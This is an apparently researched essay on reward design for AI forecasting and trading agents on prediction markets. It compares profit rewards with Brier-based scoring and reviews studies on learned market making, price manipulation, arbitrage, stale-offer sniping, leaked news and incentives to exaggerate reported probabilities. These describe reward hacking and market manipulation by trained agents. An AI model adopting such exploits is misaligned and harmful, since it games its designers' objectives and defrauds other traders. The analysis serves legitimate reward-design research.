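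Earlier researchers had found that market makers trained this way tend to stop trading. In the design Lejmi started from, the trained agent did nothing between 61% and 98% of the time, depending on the run. When Lejmi removed the option of doing nothing, the agent mostly quoted so far from the market that nobody accepted its offers. Not trading gives a reward of exactly zero with no noise, and a penalty for holding inventory makes it even more attractive. Variance can therefore lead an agent to stop trading instead of using a low-risk strategy.

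Lejmi tried several remedies, including using one agent to post quotes and another to manage the resulting position. The table gives average results per episode on the held-out day, in ticks (the smallest price step). The last column divides the loss by the average volume Lejmi reports.

| Design | Result per episode, ticks | Units traded per episode | Loss per unit, ticks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, retrained | −46.1 | 14 | 3.3 |
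| Lejmi's single agent | −9.6 | 8 | 1.2 |
| Two agents, quoter paid only for spread | −72.3 | 28 | 2.6 |
| Quoter also receives a share of the total | −41.0 | 17 | 2.4 |
| Quoter also charged when the price moves against its trades | −5.9 | 8 | 0.7 |
| Both changes, with a limit on losses | −4.3 | 5.5 | 0.8 |

Rewarding the quoter only for the spread gave the worst result, because it traded heavily with better-informed traders and left the losses to its partner. The better designs lost less per trade and also traded less. None of the designs made money on average in the regular tests, even without fees, so the prediction that an agent trained on profit would discover market making looks too simple. One training run per design and four days of data can't settle the question. The tests also used five-minute Bitcoin contracts, where makers face some of the fastest takers.

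Lejmi's agents contained a component that forecast how the midpoint would move over the next few steps. It learned from its squared error, not from the profit reward. Two of the designs passed its predictions to the quoter, but Lejmi didn't test how much these predictions contributed.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, trained small language models on their own profit, using GRPO in simulated markets. In the trading game, each model is given the true value of an asset, so it has nothing to forecast, and chooses how much to order. Large orders move the price against it. After practicing against copies of itself, a model with 0.6 billion parameters learned to order exactly the number in its prompt. At one setting this earned 15% more than competitive play, as much as a cartel would. But the model traded the same way when it was alone in the market, so it had learned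 a fixed habit that happened to be profitable.

In their pricing game, a price war would have been profitable against a rival that kept undercutting, but the models rarely tried one, and none learned it. When the researchers forced price wars into training, the models learned them, though mostly only in the situations where they had been forced. An agent that never buys a complete set likewise gets no reward for doing so and won't learn to. A larger model was presumably trained on text about arbitrage and may try it unprompted, so these small models are weak evidence of what it would do.

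*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) describes an agent trained to trade in a simulated market where forecasting could not produce a profit. The agent had to finish with no position, so it could profit only by moving the price. In that market, an order ten times as large moves the price only 1.26 times as far. A trader can push the price up with many small purchases, then sell in a few large orders that barely push it down. The agent found profitable versions of this scheme when random price movements were moderate, but failed when they were large. The scheme's expected profit is the same at every level of volatility, so noise alone determined whether the agent could learn it. The agent had no concept of manipulation, and a reward based on Polymarket profit would likewise not have distinguished last-second pushes on Bitcoin's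 price from accurate predictions.

Two projects have used market rewards to train language models on stocks. Deng, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaQuanter*, trained a single agent that gathers information with software tools before trading. The model in *Trading-R1* (2025) makes one of five calls, from strong sell to strong buy, and its market reward depends on how much the stock beats or trails the overall market, less a trading cost. Without subtracting the market's return, a model could earn reward in a rising market by buying anything. The reward for each call is capped in both directions, and wrong calls lose more than right ones gain. Noise still makes stock-trading models hard to evaluate. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, a single run over a year of trading was too little to tell most models apart.

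Researchers who train language models on prediction-market questions have mostly avoided using profit as the reward. *Do Your Own Research* uses one minus the Brier score, partly because the score is bounded, which keeps the training updates steadier. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) trains the model to match the market price on the 512 Polymarket questions with the highest volume. A model that matched the price perfectly would be a decent forecaster but would never have a reason to trade.

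### The case for profit

An agent can get a good Brier score by copying the market price. On Ye and colleagues' test events, the best of 12 models scored 0.546 and the market scored 0.498, so an agent that repeated the price would have beaten all of them without doing any research. Ye and colleagues therefore keep the price out of the prompt, and *Do Your Own Research* hid its price tools during training. A profit reward doesn't need this precaution, because an agent that agrees with the price sees no trade to profit from.

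An agent also profits most from information that the market lacks. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026), researchers placed a simulated $1 bet every hour on an AI agent's latest estimate of an economic figure. A correct bet gains 25 cents at a price of 80 cents and $4 at a price of 20 cents, so an agent earns far more by finding something new in the data than by confirming what everybody expects. These uneven payoffs also make profit noisier. At a price of 5 cents, each bet either gains $19 or loses $1, so one lucky long shot can outweigh many sound predictions.

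A trading test can expose faults that an average score hides. Crane and Strumpf cite the argument that a model can have a good average daily Brier score even if its forecast drifts predictably toward the final result. If a forecaster knows next week's number will be higher, this week's is too low, and a trader who relied on it would have bought too little. In the 2024 Senate races, a simulated trader who believed *The Economist*'s model lost 7 cents per dollar, while one who believed FiveThirtyEight's made 5 cents. In the presidential race, however, profit and the Brier score ranked the forecasters in the same order. These results also depend on a single election night, when many races moved together.

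People often argue that profit is hard to fake, which is a good argument for live trading with real money but a poor one for training in a replay. On a live exchange, anyone who loses money to the agent has every reason to stop trading with it. Traders also lose money when they exaggerate, unlike people who only publish forecasts. In a replay, the traders on the other side are a recording and can't withdraw their offers.

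Even arbitrage profit is connected to accuracy. When contracts on candidates A, B and C cost 40, 33 and 22 cents, an arbitrageur who buys all three pushes their total price from 95 cents toward a dollar. Raising each price by 1.67 cents would reduce the total squared error by 0.0008 whoever wins. That improvement is tiny, and the agent that produced it would know nothing more about the election. Slightly more consistent prices are worth having, but rewarding this kind of profit would do very little to produce an AI that can forecast elections.

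The more serious objection is that profit combines several things in one number. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov point out that an account's results reflect its choice of markets, bet sizes, timing and accuracy, and that a model with good predictions and poor timing can look just like a cautious model with bad predictions. This only causes confusion in a ranking, but training uses the number to change the model. Suppose an agent correctly judges a 50-cent contract to be worth 52 cents, but pays 2.75 cents in spread and fees to buy it, losing three-quarters of a cent on average. Over many such trades, training makes the agent less likely to repeat every step that led to the trade, including the research behind the correct forecast.

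## Can the reward be changed so that profit measures forecasting?

Ana's correct 52% forecast lost money because she paid a spread and a fee to act on it. If the training environment let her trade at the midpoint without a fee, the same forecast would earn 2 cents a contract. Other rule changes can each remove only some of the ways to profit without forecasting.

### Six changes to the trading rules

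If the agent may make only one trade per question and must hold it to resolution, it can't resell after a price move or reuse the same money every day, so a forecast about next year counts as much as one about tomorrow. Ben can still post one bid per market and earn his cent on average, but he bears the whole risk of the outcome. Other strategies still work. The rule allows buying A, B and C because that is one trade on each of three questions, Ana can still take the 60-cent offer on the minister, and Cleo already planned to hold her NO contracts to resolution.

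The environment can also record the midpoint at one moment, let the agent trade any quantity at that price without a fee, and accept no posted orders. This prevents market making, but it lets the agent trade at a price nobody has offered. Suppose three candidates have bids of 37, 30 and 24 cents and asks of 41, 34 and 28. A complete set costs $1.03 in the real market but 97 cents at the midpoints, so the frozen prices create an arbitrage that real traders don't have. In a thin market with one bid at 2 cents and one ask at 40, the midpoint of 21 cents means very little, and an agent could earn reward just by learning which way such midpoints tend to be wrong.

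The easiest change is to leave liquidity rewards, rebates and interest out of the reward. This ends Emil's farming and stops an agent from holding YES and NO together to collect Polymarket's 4%, but it doesn't affect trading profit.

Netting can stop an agent from profiting on complete sets. The environment adds up the agent's positions on linked contracts and gives no credit for the part that pays the same whatever happens. One way to do this is to rescale the prices, as Ye and colleagues do when they turn Forecast-Dojo's multi-candidate prices into probabilities. For example, dividing prices of 39, 32 and 26 cents by their total gives 40.2, 33.0 and 26.8 cents, so a complete set costs exactly a dollar and earns nothing. But if an unlisted outsider has a 3% chance of winning, the original prices were right, and the agent can profit by selling all three candidates at the inflated prices.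 Netting also requires identifying which contracts are linked, which is easy for candidates in one race but hard for a market on the winner and another on the winning margin.

The reward can use a later price for either the purchase or the sale. Using it for the purchase removes the gain from speed. If the environment charges Ana the price five minutes after the newspaper report, she pays 95 cents for the minister contract instead of 60 and expects to make nothing. Like the replay test, this change gives no credit for reading a long court ruling quickly and correctly.

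Selling at a later quote instead of holding to settlement removes much of the noise from profit. *ForecastGym* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting agents, valued the same trades both ways for four models that had forecast without seeing the price. The trades lost 10.9 to 13.8 cents per dollar staked when sold at the next recorded state of the market, and 3.7 to 5.7 cents when held to settlement, where every 95% interval included zero. The intervals were less than half as wide with the later price, so a researcher would need about a fifth as many trades for the same precision. But selling at the next price rewards an agent for predicting that price, not the event.

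The environment can hide everything published after the time of the quoted price, so that an agent can't read tonight's news and buy at this morning's price. The price may not yet reflect an article published one second before it, so it helps to leave a gap, for example by showing news up to 2:00 and a price from 2:05. Article dates are also unreliable. Forecast-Dojo takes them from publication or modification metadata or, if there is none, from the time a crawler collected the page. A page edited after publication could contain new facts under an old date.

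The table applies each change on its own, with trading profit as the reward.

| Strategy | One trade, held | Frozen midpoint, no posting | No platform payments | Netting | Later purchase price | News cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete sets | Stays | Stays | Stays | Out | Stays | Stays |
| Earning the spread | Partly | Out | Stays | Partly | Out | Stays |
| Platform rewards and interest | Stays | Partly | Out | Stays | Stays | Stays |
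| Taking stale offers | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays | Out | Only with a gap |
| Reselling after price moves | Out | Stays | Stays | Stays | Partly | Stays |
| Reading future news | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays | Partly | Out |
| Correcting known biases | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays |

### Exaggeration still pays

Even with all six changes in place, the reward has a fault. Suppose the environment applies the 2(p − q) betting rule to the agent's reported probability p and the price q. If the true probability is p\*, the average profit is

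$$2(p-q)(p^*-q).$$

With q and p\* fixed, this rises in a straight line with p. Whenever the event is likelier than the price implies, the report that earns the most is 100%. Subtracting (p − q)² changes that, because

$$2(p-q)(p^*-q)-(p-q)^2=(p^*-q)^2-(p-p^*)^2.$$

The agent can't affect the first term on the right, and the second is smallest when p equals p\*. What remains is the Brier gain over the market, by the same identity that split agents' profit into accuracy and disagreement. Here is the calculation for a 50-cent contract on an event with a true probability of 60%:

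| Report | Average profit, cents | (p − q)², cents | Brier gain, cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 60% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 70% | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 90% | 8 | 16 | −8 |
| 100% | 10 | 25 | −15 |

An agent trained on the second column would learn to say 100%. An agent trained on the last would learn to say 60%.

The subtraction can be built into the market's prices. In older automated market makers, a formula raises the price as a trader buys. Gu and colleagues prove that when a trader in such a market buys until the price reaches their own forecast, the extra cost cancels the disagreement term. With the Brier score, the price climbs steadily from its starting point q to the trader's forecast p, so the average price paid is halfway between them. Suppose the price starts at 50 cents and the true probability is 60%. An agent that forecasts 60% buys 0.2 contracts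 at an average of 55 cents and makes 1 cent on average. An agent that forecasts 90% buys 0.8 contracts at an average of 70 cents and loses 8 cents on average. In a simulator that charges these prices, profit on a single question measures forecasting.

The market price then no longer affects training. GRPO compares each attempt at a question with the group's average, and the market's Brier score is the same for every attempt, so it cancels. Training on this corrected profit is therefore the same as training on the plain Brier score, which several teams have already done.

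### Benchmarks that score probabilities

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov built Foresight Arena around the Brier gain, which they call the Alpha Score. Agents never trade. Each round has about seven Polymarket questions, and agents submit a sealed forecast for each by a deadline, so they can't copy each other. The benchmark records the market midpoint at the deadline, and an agent that repeats this midpoint as its forecast scores zero. Their sample agent starts its research in the last ten minutes before the deadline, so the market has slightly more time to absorb news than the agent does, as if the agent had to buy at a slightly later price.

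The published leaderboard is a simulation with placeholder model names. Three simulated agents that had information the price did not reflect scored between +0.003 and +0.005 after about 350 forecasts. The standard errors were as large as the scores, so the benchmark could not distinguish any of these agents from the market.

Forecast-Dojo replays old Polymarket events and asks for a forecast on several dates during each one, so an agent can revise its forecast without trading. Ye and colleagues also used it to fine-tune a 30-billion-parameter model on transcripts from a larger one, without reinforcement learning. The model's Brier score, summed over all outcomes, fell from 0.924 to 0.749. A uniform guess scores 0.771, so the model did worse than guessing before it was fine-tuned.

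### Training on a proper scoring rule

In the most relevant run, *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, on 1,028 Forecast-Dojo events. The model searched dated news, read articles and reported probabilities, and its reward was the negative Brier score plus a penalty for badly formatted answers. The table gives results on 230 later events, with market and Claude rows for comparison.

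| Forecaster | Brier score (all outcomes) | Top choice correct |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 0.771 | 22.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.731 | 41.6% |
| Trained on one date per event | 0.668 | 47.2% |
| Trained on several dates per event | 0.626 | 50.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 0.624 | 50.0% |
| Market price | 0.498 | 64.5% |

The trained model caught up with a stronger one but remained far behind the market. Training on several dates helped most on forecasts more than 14 days ahead (by 0.072) and least on those within three days (by 0.017). A reward based on account growth would instead have pushed training toward questions that resolve soon.

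To find out what the model had learned, Ye and colleagues had other models make forecasts using the articles it had found. Those articles improved the other models' Brier scores by only 0.011 to 0.016. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained one scored better by about 0.06. So it had learned a little about searching and much more about turning evidence into probabilities.

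Ye and colleagues also found that GRPO can undo the benefit of a proper score when it divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation, as many versions do. When a model's reports cluster around 80% for an event whose true probability is 80%, raising a report by one percentage point improves the Brier score by about 0.004 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.016 if it doesn't. The event is four times as likely to happen as not, so the two effects balance. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the effects the same size, so the likelier outcome now has more influence. By their formula, training then moves the report toward 94%, and from there toward 98%. In their experiments, removing the division improved the probabilities and left accuracy about the same.

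This may be one reason for the warning in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) that long training on outcomes can drive forecasts toward 0% or 100%. In the experiments for Amit Levy's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, models trained on outcomes instead ended up answering 50% to every question, which Levy blamed on noise. In a note of October 2026, he added that he had not removed the standard deviation, which weakened the result. Dividing by it pushes reports away from 50%, however, so noise still looks like the better explanation.

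Levy had measured the noise separately, using school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. A small model rewarded for closeness to the right answer got about 75% correct after 512 examples. In another test, a weighted coin flip replaced the right answer, so that 60 became 100 with 60% probability and 0 otherwise. The model then got about 65% correct, slightly worse than the 67.5% it reached with feedback only on formatting.

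He therefore used Polymarket prices as training targets. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, write that training on prices instead of outcomes reduces variance but adds bias, since prices arrive often but contain other traders' errors. The Substack writer ivy0, in *Reinforcement Learning on Forecasting Will Give Us a Superhuman Forecaster*, reports starting with prices because training was more stable, then switching to real outcomes to avoid those biases. The improvement was then much larger, but the test had only 100 questions and the training environment had also changed.

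*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) tested whether models trained on scores could also make money. It trained models on 10,000 real and 90,000 synthetic questions. Seven of the models combined reached a Brier score of 0.190, better than much larger models of the time. Simulated bets of about $520 on Polymarket then earned $52, a return of 10%, and the return was 20% on questions where market prices implied an uncertain outcome. The total bet is too small to show much about real trading.

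Training of this kind is now easy to repeat. Thinking Machines, a company that sells model training, has published a recipe, *Forecasting with RL*, that uses 1,024 questions and a strictly proper reward. With a 27-billion-parameter model, the average reward on held-out questions rose from 0.80 to 0.81 in the first 16 of 128 steps. The best forecasting systems may not need such training. According to Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, the most successful systems in forecasting tournaments have combined general-purpose models with good research tools, and Mantic, a forecasting company, knew of nobody who had trained those models specifically to forecast.

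### What a scoring rule costs

A scoring rule gives an agent no reason to look for questions worth answering, because a Brier gain of 0.01 on a Czech football match counts as much as the same gain on a war. Profit does somewhat better, since there is more money to win in markets that many people care about, but it also favors markets where people bet carelessly. The designer can instead multiply each question's score by a weight fixed in advance. This keeps a proper score proper, but somebody has to choose the weights. Foresight Arena in effect chooses by popularity, since it selects markets with high recent trading volume.

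If an agent can choose its own questions, the plain Brier score also rewards it for picking nearly certain events. Scoring the agent on its gain over the market removes this incentive, because a forecast of 99% gets no reward when the price is 99 cents.

But this reward also gives no credit for reaching the market's price independently. If Ana works out 60% from the evidence and the contract costs 60 cents, she scores the same as an agent that read the price off the screen, though only Ana would be useful on a question with no market. Hiding the price during training and using the plain Brier score gives her credit, as long as the price doesn't leak in through other material. When Levy checked 1,024 news summaries he had given his models, one contained the exact Polymarket price and seven contained figures close to it.

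An agent that can see the price can copy it and be sure of neither gaining nor losing, while any disagreement risks a loss. Lejmi's market makers faced a similar choice and mostly stopped trading, so a forecaster trained this way might learn to stop researching. Models without such training show little sign of this. When *ForecastGym* showed Gemini 3.8 Flash the market price, the model kept about half of its disagreement with the price and seldom copied it outright.

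The Brier gain also still rewards Cleo for forecasting 3% wherever the market price is 5%. Replacing the market price with the corrected price of 3%, as in the substitution test, fixes this. Cleo then gains zero and Dina gains 0.0016 per contract. But the correction has to come from earlier data, and biases change. In Polymarket's weather markets, long shots were no longer overpriced two days ahead by July, so a correction fitted in the spring would have credited agents for ignoring the correction.

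The choice of training questions can also introduce bias. Ye and colleagues say they removed Forecast-Dojo events in which the market already gave the right answer a probability near 100%. Suppose the market gives each of 100 events a 97% chance, and 97 of them happen. Such a filter would drop those 97 and keep the three surprises, so an agent trained on the remaining events would learn that near-certainties usually fail. The filter would also make the market look less accurate than it was, although the market still beat all 12 models. Dropping events based on price alone, regardless of outcome, would avoid both problems.
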